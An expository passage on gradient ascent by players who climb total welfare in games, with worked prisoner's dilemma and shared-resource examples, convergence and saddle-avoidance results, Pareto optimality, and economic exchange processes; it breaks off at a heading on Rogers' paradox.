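# Gradient ascent by cooperative players in games, and whether it reaches Pareto-optimal outcomes

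## What does it mean for players to climb total welfare together?

Gradient ascent is a method for finding high values of a function by starting at some point and repeatedly taking a small step in the direction of steepest increase. In game theory it serves as a simple model of learning. Several players each choose a strategy, the choices together determine everyone's payoffs, and each player repeatedly makes small adjustments to its own strategy. In most of the literature each player climbs its own payoff, but in other work the players climb the sum of everyone's payoffs. The main question is where this shared climb stops, and in particular whether it stops at a Pareto-optimal outcome, where no player can do better without another doing worse.

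### Games, profiles and total welfare

In a game with n players, each player i picks a strategy xᵢ. The full list of strategies, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), is called a strategy profile. Player i's payoff uᵢ(x) depends on the whole profile, including the other players' strategies.

Gradient ascent needs strategies that can change by small amounts. Some already can, such as the effort someone puts into a shared project. When a player has only a few separate actions, game theorists usually use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action, and work with expected payoffs, the averages over the resulting random play. With two players and two actions each, one probability per player is enough. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) treats the two probabilities as a point in a unit square and each player's expected payoff as a surface over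 it. A strategy can also take more than one number. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), the same players meet round after round, and a strategy consists of two probabilities, one of cooperating after the other player cooperated and one of cooperating after the other player defected.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile at which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A profile is Pareto-optimal (or strongly Pareto-optimal, where the difference matters) if no other profile makes someone better off and no one worse off. It is weakly Pareto-optimal, which is easier to satisfy, if no other profile makes everyone better off. Suppose player 1 gets 10 whatever happens, while player 2 gets 0 at one profile and 5 at another. The profile with payoffs 10 and 0 is weakly Pareto-optimal because player 1 cannot gain, but it is not strongly Pareto-optimal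 because player 2 could get 5 without making player 1 worse off. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) describes Nash equilibrium as a notion of individual rationality and weak Pareto optimality as a minimal notion of collective rationality, and notes that in some games no profile satisfies both.

Total welfare is the plain sum

W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x).

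*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls total welfare "utilitarian social welfare", and *Optimal Learning Dynamics of Multi Agents in Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Nakamura and colleagues, 2020) calls it "total fitness".

A profile that maximizes W must be Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped someone and hurt no one would raise the sum. But many Pareto-optimal profiles do not maximize W.

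Adding payoffs also assumes that one unit means the same thing for every player. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by ten leaves the Nash equilibria and the Pareto-optimal profiles unchanged, but it may change which profile maximises W, because player 1 now counts for ten times as much. With equal weights, then, the choice of units determines how much each player counts. Yan and colleagues also allow a weighted sum, in which a regulator decides this explicitly.

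### Two rules that differ by one term

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each variable. Each slope, or partial derivative, measures how fast the function rises as that variable increases and the others are held fixed. Together, the slopes give the direction of steepest ascent. In a game, player i can change only xᵢ, so it uses only the slopes for xᵢ. We still need to specify whose payoff those slopes measure.

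Under selfish gradient dynamics, each player follows the slope of its own payoff:

dxᵢ/dt = ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ.

Under cooperative gradient dynamics, each player follows the slope of total welfare:

dxᵢ/dt = ∂W/∂xᵢ.

These equations are in continuous time, the limit of many very small steps. In a simulation, a player multiplies the slope by a step size and adds the result to its current strategy. If the step would carry a probability below 0 or above 1, the player stops at the boundary. Some authors also let players move at different speeds, which these equations leave out. *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs* (Cheng, Deng and Ma, 2025) presents both rules side by side.

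Since W is a sum, its slope is a sum as well, and player i's own payoff is one of the terms:

∂W/∂xᵢ = ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ + (the sum of ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other players j).

The bracketed term is the external effect, the change in the other players' payoffs caused by a small change in player i's strategy. The two rules differ only in this term, which a cooperative player includes and a selfish player omits. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026), which deals with players who choose among finitely many actions, calls the other players' combined payoff "residual welfare". The external effect is therefore the slope of player i's residual welfare with respect to player i's own strategy.

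The public goods model of Cheng and colleagues illustrates the term. Player i puts in effort xᵢ, incurs a cost that depends only on that effort, and receives a benefit that depends on a weighted sum of everybody's efforts. A selfish player weighs only its own extra benefit against its own extra cost. A cooperative player also counts the extra benefit that its effort brings to each of the others, multiplied by the weight that links them. The weights can be negative, as in the paper's example of peer review, where a referee's effort helps the conference as a whole but may hurt the author of a weak submission. A cooperative player therefore puts in less effort than a selfish one when the harm to others outweighs the help.

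The external effect also shows why selfish players tend to miss chances to raise total welfare. Suppose they stop somewhere away from the boundaries. Each player's own slope is then zero, so the slope of W in that player's strategy is just the external effect. Unless that is zero too, the player could raise the total with a small move that would barely lower its own payoff, since it is at the flat top of its own payoff curve, but the selfish rule gives it no reason to do so.

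Economists usually approach the same term through taxes and subsidies. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, work with costs instead of payoffs and define a player's externality as the slope of the social cost minus the slope of the player's own cost. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022) explains that if a planner charges every player its externality, any change in a player's strategy alters that player's total cost by exactly as much as it alters the social cost. A selfish player who faces these charges therefore moves just as a cooperative player would without them. The charges change the players' payoffs, whereas cooperative gradient dynamics change the rule players use to update their strategies.

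"Cooperative" here describes only the rule that each player follows when it adjusts its own strategy. The word has a different meaning in cooperative game theory, which studies which coalitions form and how they divide the gains when their members can make binding agreements. The players here make no such agreements and have no gains to divide.

### Where a path can end

A fixed point is a profile at which the dynamics stop moving. This happens when every slope the players use is zero, or when any nonzero slopes push against a boundary that the players cannot cross. A fixed point is asymptotically stable if the dynamics return to it after any small enough disturbance. For players climbing W, a peak is stable in this sense but the bottom of a valley is not, although both are fixed points. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting profiles from which the dynamics end up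 there. A game can have several stable fixed points, in which case the outcome depends on where the players begin.

In a potential game, whenever a player changes its own strategy, its gain equals the change in a single function, called the potential. Selfish players therefore all climb the same function, though it need not be W. In a common-interest game, which Singh and colleagues call a team game, all players receive the same payoff. Each player's payoff is then W divided by n, so the selfish and cooperative rules point in the same direction and differ only in speed. In any game, cooperative gradient dynamics are the same as selfish dynamics in the common-interest game created by replacing every player's payoff with W.

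### The prisoner's dilemma under both rules

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case where the rules lead to different outcomes. Two players each either cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, with player 1's first in each cell, come from *SA-IGA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper on learning algorithms that take account of other players' payoffs.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
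|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Zhang and colleagues describe gradient ascent on the sum of the payoffs as a "natural modification" of selfish gradient ascent for games like this one.

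Let p be the probability that player 1 cooperates and q the probability that player 2 does. Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives player 1's expected payoff:

u₁ = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

By symmetry, u₂ = 1 − q + 4p − pq. Player 1's own slope is

∂u₁/∂p = −1 − q,

which is negative for every possible q. A selfish player 1 always lowers p, and a selfish player 2 always lowers q for the same reason. They end at p = q = 0, where each gets 1 and the total is 2.

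Adding the two payoffs gives W = 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq, with slope

∂W/∂p = 3 − 2q,

which is positive for every possible q, since q is at most 1. Cooperative players always raise p and q, and they end at p = q = 1, where each gets 3 and the total is 6. The gap between the slopes is the external effect, ∂u₂/∂p = 4 − q. Per unit of extra cooperation, player 1 gives up between 1 and 2 and player 2 gains between 3 and 4. The trade is worth making at every point in the square, but the player who bears the cost is not the one who gets the benefit.

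Suppose both players start at one half, and each adds 0.1 times its slope at every step.

| Step | Selfish: p and q | Selfish: W | Cooperative: p and q | Cooperative: W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 4.50 | 0.500 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 3.86 | 0.700 | 5.22 |
| 2 | 0.215 | 3.20 | 0.860 | 5.68 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 2.54 | 0.988 | 5.98 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 6.00 |

Each selfish player's first step would raise its own payoff if the other player stayed put. If player 1 alone had moved from 0.5 to 0.35, its payoff would have risen by about 0.23 while player 2's fell by about 0.53. But both players take that step, so each loses more from the other's move than it gains from its own.

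Both end points lie at corners of the square, where the slopes are not zero and the boundary stops the movement. Each is asymptotically stable under its own rule and has the entire square as its basin of attraction, so in this game the starting point does not affect where the players end up. The prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game, with potential −p − q − pq, so selfish players climb a common function too. That function is highest at mutual defection, where total welfare W is lowest.

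Much of this result depends on the specific payoffs. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines the prisoner's dilemma only by the order of a player's payoffs, which from highest to lowest come from defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Raising the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 7 keeps that order, and selfish players still end at mutual defection. But the total is now 7 when only one player cooperates, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. Total welfare becomes 2 + 5p + 5q − 6pq, and its slope in p, 5 − 6q, is negative once q exceeds five sixths. If the cooperative players start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, player 1 ends up always cooperating, while player 2 cooperates slightly more at first, then less and less until it always defects. Their final payoffs are 0 and 7.

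That outcome is Pareto-optimal and has the highest total in the game, but player 1 would have been better off under mutual defection, with a payoff of 1. This can happen because W ignores how the total is divided, and Pareto optimality doesn't rule it out either. Climbing W alone therefore doesn't guarantee that every player does at least as well as at a chosen baseline, such as the original Nash equilibrium. Yan and colleagues add this requirement as a separate condition, called individual rationality, and let a regulator move money between the players to meet it.

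## When is a Pareto-optimal profile a stable end point of the climb?

Cooperative players using gradient ascent do not always settle at a Pareto-optimal profile. They can settle at a profile that is worse for everyone than some other profile. They can also drift away from a Pareto-optimal profile, where no player could do better without hurting another.

### Does the climb settle?

Along the path, total welfare changes at the rate

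dW/dt = Σ (∂W/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dt) = Σ (∂W/∂xᵢ)².

The first step uses the chain rule, and the second substitutes the cooperative rule dxᵢ/dt = ∂W/∂xᵢ. The right-hand side is the squared length of the gradient, so W rises at every profile except a fixed point. The players therefore can't cycle, because returning to an earlier profile would require W to fall. *Approximation of solutions of parameter-dependent problems by residual neural networks* (2026) derives the same identity with a minus sign, for a process that descends a function. Most of the mathematical literature is about descent, but climbing W is the same as descending −W, so those results also apply here.

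The total W may keep rising and never settle, as happens when W = x₁ + x₂ and the strategies have no upper limit. A compact strategy set (one that is bounded and includes its edges) prevents this. W then has a maximum, so it can rise only by a finite amount along the path. That amount is the squared gradient added up over time, so the gradient must shrink towards zero if W is smooth. Probabilities form a compact set, and so do capped levels of effort.

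At the boundary of a compact set, however, the gradient may point outside the set. Nakayama and colleagues note, for instance, that plain ascent on the total may leave the set of allowed strategies in their restless bandit game. The usual remedy is projection, which removes the part of the movement that would cross the boundary, just as the players in the prisoner's dilemma stopped at 0 and 1. W then rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the remaining gradient, so the argument above still works.

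Real players also move in steps, and even small steps can overshoot together because all the players correct the same error at once. Suppose n players share a resource such as a fishing ground. Player i uses an amount xᵢ between 0 and 1, total use is X, and player i's payoff is xᵢ(1 − X), so each unit is worth less as total use rises. Total welfare is W = X(1 − X), which is highest at X = 1/2, and its slope with respect to each xᵢ is 1 − 2X. If each player adds 0.1 times this slope, the gap between X and 1/2 is multiplied by 1 − 0.2n at every step. With two players, the gap shrinks by 40% each time. With ten players who start at X = 0.7, total use alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 without end. With twenty players who start from the same total in equal shares, everyone cuts back to zero, then everyone returns with 0.1 each. Total use then alternates between 0 and 2, and W between 0 and −2.

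In general, a step size below 2/L guarantees that each step raises W, where L is the largest possible ratio of the change in the gradient to the change in the profile. Here L is 2n, so the limit is 1/n, which shrinks as the number of players grows.

### One limit or endless wandering

Even if the gradient shrinks to zero, the path may not converge to a single point. The fixed points may form a continuum, as they do in the shared-resource game, where every split of X = 1/2 is a fixed point. A path could come ever closer to such a set while sliding along it forever. *Approximation of solutions of parameter-dependent problems by residual neural networks* notes that this can happen in general, but not if the function is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point.

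The mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved this. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, set out the argument, which begins from an inequality that holds near any point z at which an analytic function has zero gradient:

length of ∇W(x) ≥ c·|W(x) − W(z)|^ρ, with c > 0 and ρ < 1.

So the gradient can't be too small while W is noticeably below its limit. The gradient's length is the amount W rises per unit of distance travelled, so the players can't travel far when little rise remains. Integrating shows that the rest of the path has length at most (remaining rise)^(1−ρ) divided by c(1 − ρ). Because its length is finite, the path must converge to a single point. *The convergence problem for dissipative autonomous systems* (2015) states the general result that every bounded solution of an analytic gradient system converges.

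In the shared-resource game, the remaining rise is (X − 1/2)² and the gradient's length is 2√n·|X − 1/2|, so ρ = 1/2 and c = 2√n. If two players start at (0.5, 0.2), then X = 0.7 and their path can be at most 0.2/√2 long, or about 0.141. Both face the same slope, so they cut back by the same amount and stop at (0.4, 0.1), exactly that distance from where they started.

Analyticity is a mild assumption in games because, with mixed strategies, expected payoffs are polynomials in the players' probabilities, and polynomials are analytic. For polynomials on a box or a set of probabilities, the single-limit result also holds for projected gradient steps with step size below 1/L.

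The exponent ρ determines how fast the climb converges. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) shows that the distance to the limit shrinks by at least a constant factor per step when ρ is at most 1/2, and more slowly when ρ is larger. At the flat peak of W = −x⁴, where ρ is 3/4, the bound after k steps is proportional to 1/√k, so taking 100 times as many steps makes it only 10 times smaller.

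### Telling peaks from saddles

For analytic payoffs, compact strategy sets and small enough steps, the climb settles at one fixed point. Absil and Kurdyka show that, in the analytic case and away from boundaries, a fixed point is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict local maximum of W, higher than every other profile nearby. Players then return to it after a small disturbance. A local maximum with equally high profiles nearby is stable in a weaker sense, in that players who start close stay close but need not return to it. Each split of X = 1/2 is stable in this weaker sense.

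Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that a local optimum is stable. Absil and Kurdyka construct a function with derivatives of every order that has a local optimum from which paths can escape to infinity, even when they start arbitrarily close to it. The function has ever smaller ripples near the optimum, and a path that gets caught at a ripple slides sideways along it forever. They also construct a stable point that isn't a local optimum, because infinitely many small bumps around it trap every path. These examples are artificial, but they explain why the theorems assume analytic functions.

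The usual test for the stability of a fixed point uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of W. Near a fixed point inside the strategy set, a small disturbance along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue μ changes over time like e^(μt). If all eigenvalues are negative (a negative definite Hessian), every small disturbance dies out and the point is asymptotically stable. One positive eigenvalue makes it unstable. If the largest eigenvalue is zero, the test is inconclusive. For example, W = −x⁴ and W = x⁴ both have a second derivative of zero at x = 0, but that point is stable for the first and unstable for the second.

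At a boundary, the slopes can make a profile stable without the Hessian test. If every player's strategy is at a limit and every slope is nonzero and points past that limit, as at mutual cooperation in the original prisoner's dilemma, the slopes keep their direction after a small disturbance, so the players return. If only some strategies are at their limits, the Hessian test applies to the rest.

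For mixed strategies, So and Ma use the fact that each player's expected payoff is linear, apart from a constant, in any one player's probabilities when the others' are held fixed. The same is true of W, so its second derivative in any one probability is zero, and the diagonal of its Hessian is all zeros. The eigenvalues therefore sum to zero and can't all be negative. The same reasoning applies to each edge and face of the strategy set, so the only asymptotically stable end points of the cooperative climb are corners, where every player picks a single action with certainty.

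### When every start succeeds

There is one large class of games in which neither the start nor the saddles matter. A function is concave if its graph never rises above any of its tangent planes:

W(y) ≤ W(x) + ∇W(x)·(y − x) for all profiles x and y.

Suppose W is concave and the strategy set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Concavity gives W(y) ≤ W(x) + ∇W(x)·(y − x) for all x and y in the set. If the players stop at x, no allowed direction has a positive slope, so the last term is zero or negative for every y. Hence W(y) ≤ W(x), and x is a global maximum. With small enough steps, the players reach the highest total from any starting point.

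If the total payoff W is concave, the climb reaches its maximum from every start, even when the individual payoffs aren't concave. In the shared-resource game, the individual payoffs xᵢ(1 − X) aren't concave in the whole profile, but their sum X(1 − X) is, so every start leads to W = 1/4. With mixed strategies, W is almost never concave. The eigenvalues of its Hessian sum to zero, so W can be concave only if they are all zero, which means W is a sum of separate terms, one for each player. Concavity isn't necessary, though. In the original prisoner's dilemma, every start leads to mutual cooperation even though W isn't concave.

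### How often do players stop at a saddle?

Outside the concave case, the players may stop at a saddle, a fixed point where W rises in some directions and falls in others. Downhill's blog post *Gradient flows and the Łojasiewicz inequality, with an application to higher-order criticality* proves that every saddle of an analytic function has at least one gradient path that ends at it. The existence of such a path doesn't determine how likely players are to be on it.

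Lee and colleagues answered this for descent without boundaries. They call a saddle strict if the Hessian has an eigenvalue whose direction leads away from the saddle, which for a climb means a positive eigenvalue. If the steps are smaller than 1/L and the start is drawn at random from a probability density over the whole space, the chance of converging to a strict saddle is zero. They illustrate the reason with a quadratic function, where each step multiplies the inward part of the distance from the saddle by a factor below 1 and the outward part by a factor above 1. Only starts with no outward part end at the saddle, and these form a line or surface of zero volume. For other functions that surface is curved, but it still has zero volume.

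Later papers removed several of the conditions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers saddles that form a continuum. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) shows that the result holds for almost every constant step size, and for a method that keeps shortening a trial step until the function improves enough. Players could use such a method only if they all measured the change in W and agreed on the same step. Saddles that aren't strict remain a problem. Musat and Boumal give the example of x³, where descent from a whole interval of starting points ends at zero, although the function keeps falling for negative x. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) identifies some non-strict saddles that descent avoids from almost every starting point.

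Boundaries cause more trouble, and strategies in games usually have them. *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn, 2018) gives a function of two variables, constrained by a single straight boundary, for which projected gradient descent reaches a strict saddle when started in a small region of positive area. The paths hit the boundary, and the gradient then holds them against it as they slide into the saddle, so they never get the inward movement that would let them escape. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the boundary a limit on one variable alone, so the same thing can happen to two players with a common payoff if one player's strategy is capped.

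The example relies on a coincidence, since the saddle sits exactly on the boundary and also has zero gradient there. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, study methods that include a form of projection in which each step covers only part of the distance to the projected point. For a broad class of functions that includes polynomials on boxes, these methods avoid the saddles from random starts after almost any tilt of the function, however slight. In a game, a tilt amounts to a tiny bonus or charge on each player's strategy. *Active manifolds, stratifications, and convergence to local minima in nonsmooth optimization* (2021) proves that on typical problems of this class a projected method with noise converges to a local optimum, provided that it stays bounded. Nouiehed and colleagues had conjectured from their example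 that noise would not help projected descent to escape. That may still hold for the exceptional cases, but those seem to be a small part of the problem.

None of these results limits how long an escape takes. Musat and Boumal's survey includes an example in which plain descent needs exponentially many steps to escape some regions near saddles, while methods with suitable noise escape in polynomial time. Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization*, show that part of the difficulty is inherent. Even on the unit square, finding a point that is approximately stationary and not a strict saddle is at least as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of local-search problems with no known method that is fast in general. They extend the result to local equilibria of two-player common-interest games with strategies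 between 0 and 1, a setting close to that of two cooperative players. The hardness applies to extreme precision, though. Some methods run in time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so getting three correct digits is feasible even if getting three hundred may not be.

### Why a maximum of a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal

Knowing that players settle at a peak doesn't yet show that the peak is Pareto-optimal. For a global peak, the argument already given for W works for any weighted sum of payoffs

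W_λ(x) = λ₁u₁(x) + … + λₙuₙ(x), with every weight λᵢ positive.

Suppose x maximises W_λ. If a profile y made someone better off and no one worse off, it would raise at least one term of the sum and lower none. Then W_λ(y) would be greater than W_λ(x), which is impossible.

If some weights are zero, the maximum is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto-optimal, since a player with zero weight could gain without changing the sum. The proof also requires a global maximum. For a local maximum, it shows only that no nearby profile makes one player better off without making another worse off, and a distant profile may still be better for everyone.

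A Pareto-optimal profile need not maximise any weighted sum of the players' payoffs. Under suitable concavity assumptions, which economists often make, every Pareto-optimal profile does maximise such a sum. Games with mixed strategies frequently violate these assumptions, and then the cooperative climb can fail to stop at a Pareto-optimal profile.

### A Pareto-optimal profile that the players leave

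The prisoner's dilemma with the lone defector's payoff raised from 5 to 7 is a case in point. With p and q as before, the payoffs are

u₁ = 1 − p + 6q − 3pq and u₂ = 1 − q + 6p − 3pq,

and the slopes of W, 5 − 6q and 5 − 6p, are both zero at p = q = 5/6. Each player gets 3.083 there, slightly more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

No independent mixing is better for both. To see this, write s for the average of p and q and d for half the difference between them. The smaller of the two payoffs is then

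1 + 5s − 3s² − 7|d| + 3d².

Since |d| is at most 1/2, the sum of the last two terms is never positive, and it is zero only when d = 0. The sum of the other terms is highest at s = 5/6, where it equals 3.083. So the worse-off player gets less than 3.083 at every other profile, which makes (5/6, 5/6) strongly Pareto-optimal.

The fixed point is also unstable. The Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −6 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are −6 and +6. If both players raise or lower their cooperation by the same amount, they return to the fixed point. If one cooperates a little more and the other a little less, the gap between them grows, because the more one player cooperates, the more the group gains from having the other defect. The table shows two players who start close to the fixed point and take steps of 0.1 times the slope.

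| Step | p | q | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.840 | 0.820 | 3.01 | 3.15 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 0.874 | 0.792 | 2.80 | 3.38 | 6.18 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.666 | 2.00 | 4.34 | 6.33 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.366 | 1.10 | 5.54 | 6.63 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7.00 |

The total payoff rises at every stage in the table, while player 1's own payoff falls. Player 1 ends with nothing because it starts out 0.02 more willing to cooperate than the other player. This gap grows by 60% at each step, so even with a lead of one millionth, player 1 would reach full cooperation in fewer than thirty steps.

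All starts with p > q lead to the corner where player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 7, and all starts with p < q lead to the opposite corner. Only starts with p = q reach the fixed point at 5/6. These starts form a line with zero area, which is consistent with the theorem of Lee and colleagues. But the theorem assumes a start drawn at random from the whole square, and players in a symmetric game may not start that way. Two identical players who both begin at one half face the same slopes, make the same moves and arrive together at 5/6, though rounding errors or noise can separate them.

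The climb thus leads from a Pareto-optimal profile with equal payoffs to another with a higher total but very unequal payoffs. If the players instead took turns defecting, with exactly one defecting in each round, each would average 3.5, which is more than the equal profile gives them. They can't do this by mixing independently, because they have to coordinate who defects in each round. If they could coordinate, (5/6, 5/6) would no longer be Pareto-optimal.

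No choice of weights makes the even profile maximize the weighted sum. The sum there is 3.083 times the total weight, while the better of the two corners gives 7 times the larger weight, which is at least 3.5 times the total weight.

### Who gains: starts, speeds and weights

In the shared-resource game, total use is the same at every end point, so the end points differ only in how the players divide it. When the two players move from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.1), player 1's payoff rises from 0.15 to 0.2, but player 2's falls from 0.06 to 0.05, so player 2 loses by cooperating. Both reduce their use by the same amount, which is a fifth of player 1's use and half of player 2's. From a more unequal start, (0.9, 0.1), player 2's use reaches zero while the total is still too high, and the players end at (0.5, 0), with payoffs of 0.25 and 0.

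W has the same value at every split, so the end point depends on where the players start, and small disturbances can shift it afterwards. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) gives conditions under which paths that start near such a continuum of optima stay near it and have bounded length. However, gradient ascent does not reverse a disturbance that moves the players along the line of splits.

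The peak reached from a given start also depends on how fast each player adjusts. If player 1 adjusts twice as fast as player 2, the same start leads to about (0.367, 0.133), because player 1 now makes two thirds of the cut. If each player's speed is proportional to its current use, both cut back in the same proportion and end at about (0.357, 0.143), with payoffs of 0.179 and 0.071. Both payoffs rise all the way there. Absil and Kurdyka remark that their stability results hold for a general class of such speed adjustments. In the interior, fixed positive speeds do not change which profiles are peaks.

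Weighting the players' payoffs is a more open way to choose who gains, and here even a small difference in weights has a large effect. If player 1's payoff has a weight of 1.01 and player 2's has a weight of 1, the weighted sum for any given total use is highest when player 1 has all of it. The even splits are then no longer fixed points, and the climb ends at (0.5, 0) from every start, though perhaps slowly. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 1.01 has the same effect, so a small change in units decides the whole division. In the prisoner's dilemma with temptation 7, doubling player 1's weight changes the slopes to 4 − 9q for player 1 and 11 − 9p for player 2. Player 2's slope is positive everywhere, so from every start player 2 ends up cooperating and player 1 ends up defecting and collecting the 7.

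### Exchange processes in which no one loses

Economists faced the same issue when they modelled how a planner or a market might move goods towards an efficient allocation. In *Commodity exchanges as gradient processes*, d'Aspremont and Tulkens (1980) consider agents who divide fixed amounts of several goods, where each agent's utility is strictly concave and depends only on its own bundle. Then every Pareto-efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum of utilities with positive weights.

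Their first process is projected gradient ascent on such a sum. Projection keeps the total amount of each good fixed, and the rule becomes

rate at which agent i receives good h = λᵢuᵢₕ − (the average of λⱼuⱼₕ over all agents j),

where uᵢₕ is the extra utility that agent i would get from a little more of good h. Goods flow to the agents with above-average weighted marginal utility. Because the sum is concave, every start leads to its maximum.

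Individual agents can lose utility during the climb. Suppose agents A and B each have a utility equal to the sum of the logarithms of their amounts of two goods. A starts with 3 units of each good and B with 1 unit of each. This allocation is already Pareto-efficient, but B's marginal utilities are three times as high as A's, so with equal weights the process moves goods from A to B until each agent has 2 units of each good. With weights of 3 for A and 1 for B, the initial allocation would not change. In general, A's final share of each good equals its share of the total weight. The weights control the division, as in the shared-resource game, but here the division changes gradually with the weights instead of jumping between all and nothing.

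The second process, which d'Aspremont and Tulkens take from the economist Edmond Malinvaud, replaces the fixed weights with ones that change along the path. Each agent's weight is 1 divided by the length of its own utility gradient. This gives every agent a gradient vᵢ of length 1, and agent i's utility then rises at a rate proportional to

the average of (1 − vᵢ·vⱼ) over all agents j.

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is never more than 1, so no term is negative and no agent becomes worse off. The process stops when all the vectors are equal, which is when every agent would trade the goods at the same rates and the allocation is Pareto-efficient. In the example above, A's and B's gradients already point the same way, so the allocation does not change.

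Their third process, also from Malinvaud, uses one good as a kind of money. Suppose A holds 3 units of good 1 and 1 of good 2, and B holds the reverse. For a little more of good 2, A would pay up to 3 times that amount in good 1, while B would give up the same amount of good 2 for a third as much good 1. The process moves good 2 from B to A at a rate of 4/3 units per unit of time. At that rate, A would pay up to 4 units of good 1 per unit of time, and B needs only 4/9 to be no worse off. The difference of 32/9 is a surplus that the two share in fixed proportions. As long as both shares are positive, both gain until no surplus remains.

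D'Aspremont and Tulkens point out that protecting everyone along the way makes a plan more acceptable to the agents but narrows the planner's choice of final distribution. The process with unit-length gradients leaves no such choice, while the one with a surplus lets the planner choose only how the surplus is shared. They also note that the two processes in which no one loses are easier to put into practice, because marginal utilities are hard to observe, whereas people's behaviour can reveal the rates at which they would trade one good for another.

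The proof does not carry over to most games, because it relies on each agent's utility depending only on its own bundle, and in most games payoffs depend on everyone's strategies. With two players, the same device still works away from the boundaries. Suppose both follow v₁ + v₂, the sum of their payoff gradients after each is scaled to length 1. Each player's payoff then changes at a rate proportional to 1 + v₁·v₂, which is never negative. With three players the device can fail, because two players' gradients may both point against the third's. In the prisoner's dilemma with temptation 7, two players who start at (0.84, 0.82) and follow the scaled rule stay close to the even profile. Player 1's payoff never falls below its initial 3.01, whereas the plain climb would have taken it to 0, but the total stays near 6.17 instead of rising to 7.

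## What does a fully solved case show? The restless bandit game

Applying the general theorems about gradient ascent to a particular game still requires finding the peaks of total welfare and checking that the players' paths stay inside the strategy set. Nakayama and colleagues did most of this for a game in which players look for a reward themselves or copy someone who has already found it. They also had people play the game in a laboratory.

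### Searching and copying

A multiarmed bandit is a slot machine with several arms, and "restless" means that the arms' payoffs change over time. Here, one arm is good and infinitely many are bad. At each step, one of N players, chosen at random, takes a turn. A player who knows the good arm plays it and gets 1. A player who doesn't gets nothing and looks for it, copying with probability rₙ and searching alone with probability 1 − rₙ. Searching alone succeeds with probability q_I. Copying succeeds with probability q_O if at least one player knows the good arm, and otherwise fails. At the end of each turn, with probability q_C/N, the good arm turns bad and another becomes good, so no player knows the good arm anymore.

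Player n's strategy is its copying rate rₙ, so a profile is a point in a cube with one dimension per player. The payoff, called fitness, is the long-run share of time for which the player knows the good arm. This assumes that players keep their rates fixed long enough for the process to settle. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori, 2017) derives the payoff formula and notes that faster changes in the rates would need a different theory.

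If a player copies at rate r and the others copy at an average rate r̄, its payoff is

w(r, r̄) = [q − a·q_O·r/(a + κ)] / (a + q),

where

q = q_I + (q_O − q_I)r, a = q_C/(1 − q_C/N), and κ = (N − 1)q_I(1 − r̄) + q_I(1 − r).

The formula comes from balancing gains of knowledge against losses. Suppose nobody knows the good arm. Only a search can end that state, and κ is the rate at which the whole group's searching does so. The arm changes at rate a, which is slightly above q_C because a change can also wipe out what a player has just found. In the long run the two flows balance, so nobody knows the good arm for a share P₀ = a/(a + κ) of the time. A player without the arm would find it at rate q if there were always someone to copy. But its copying fails whenever nobody knows the arm, which takes off q_O·r·P₀. Setting its gains equal to its losses gives

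a·w = q(1 − w) − q_O·r·P₀,

and solving for w gives the formula above.

The other players' strategies therefore affect a player only through P₀. If one player copies more, the group searches less, P₀ rises, and everyone else who copies fails more often. The external effect of copying is negative, or zero if none of the others copies. The harm comes entirely from the copier searching less, since copying takes nothing from the player being copied.

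### Rogers' paradox

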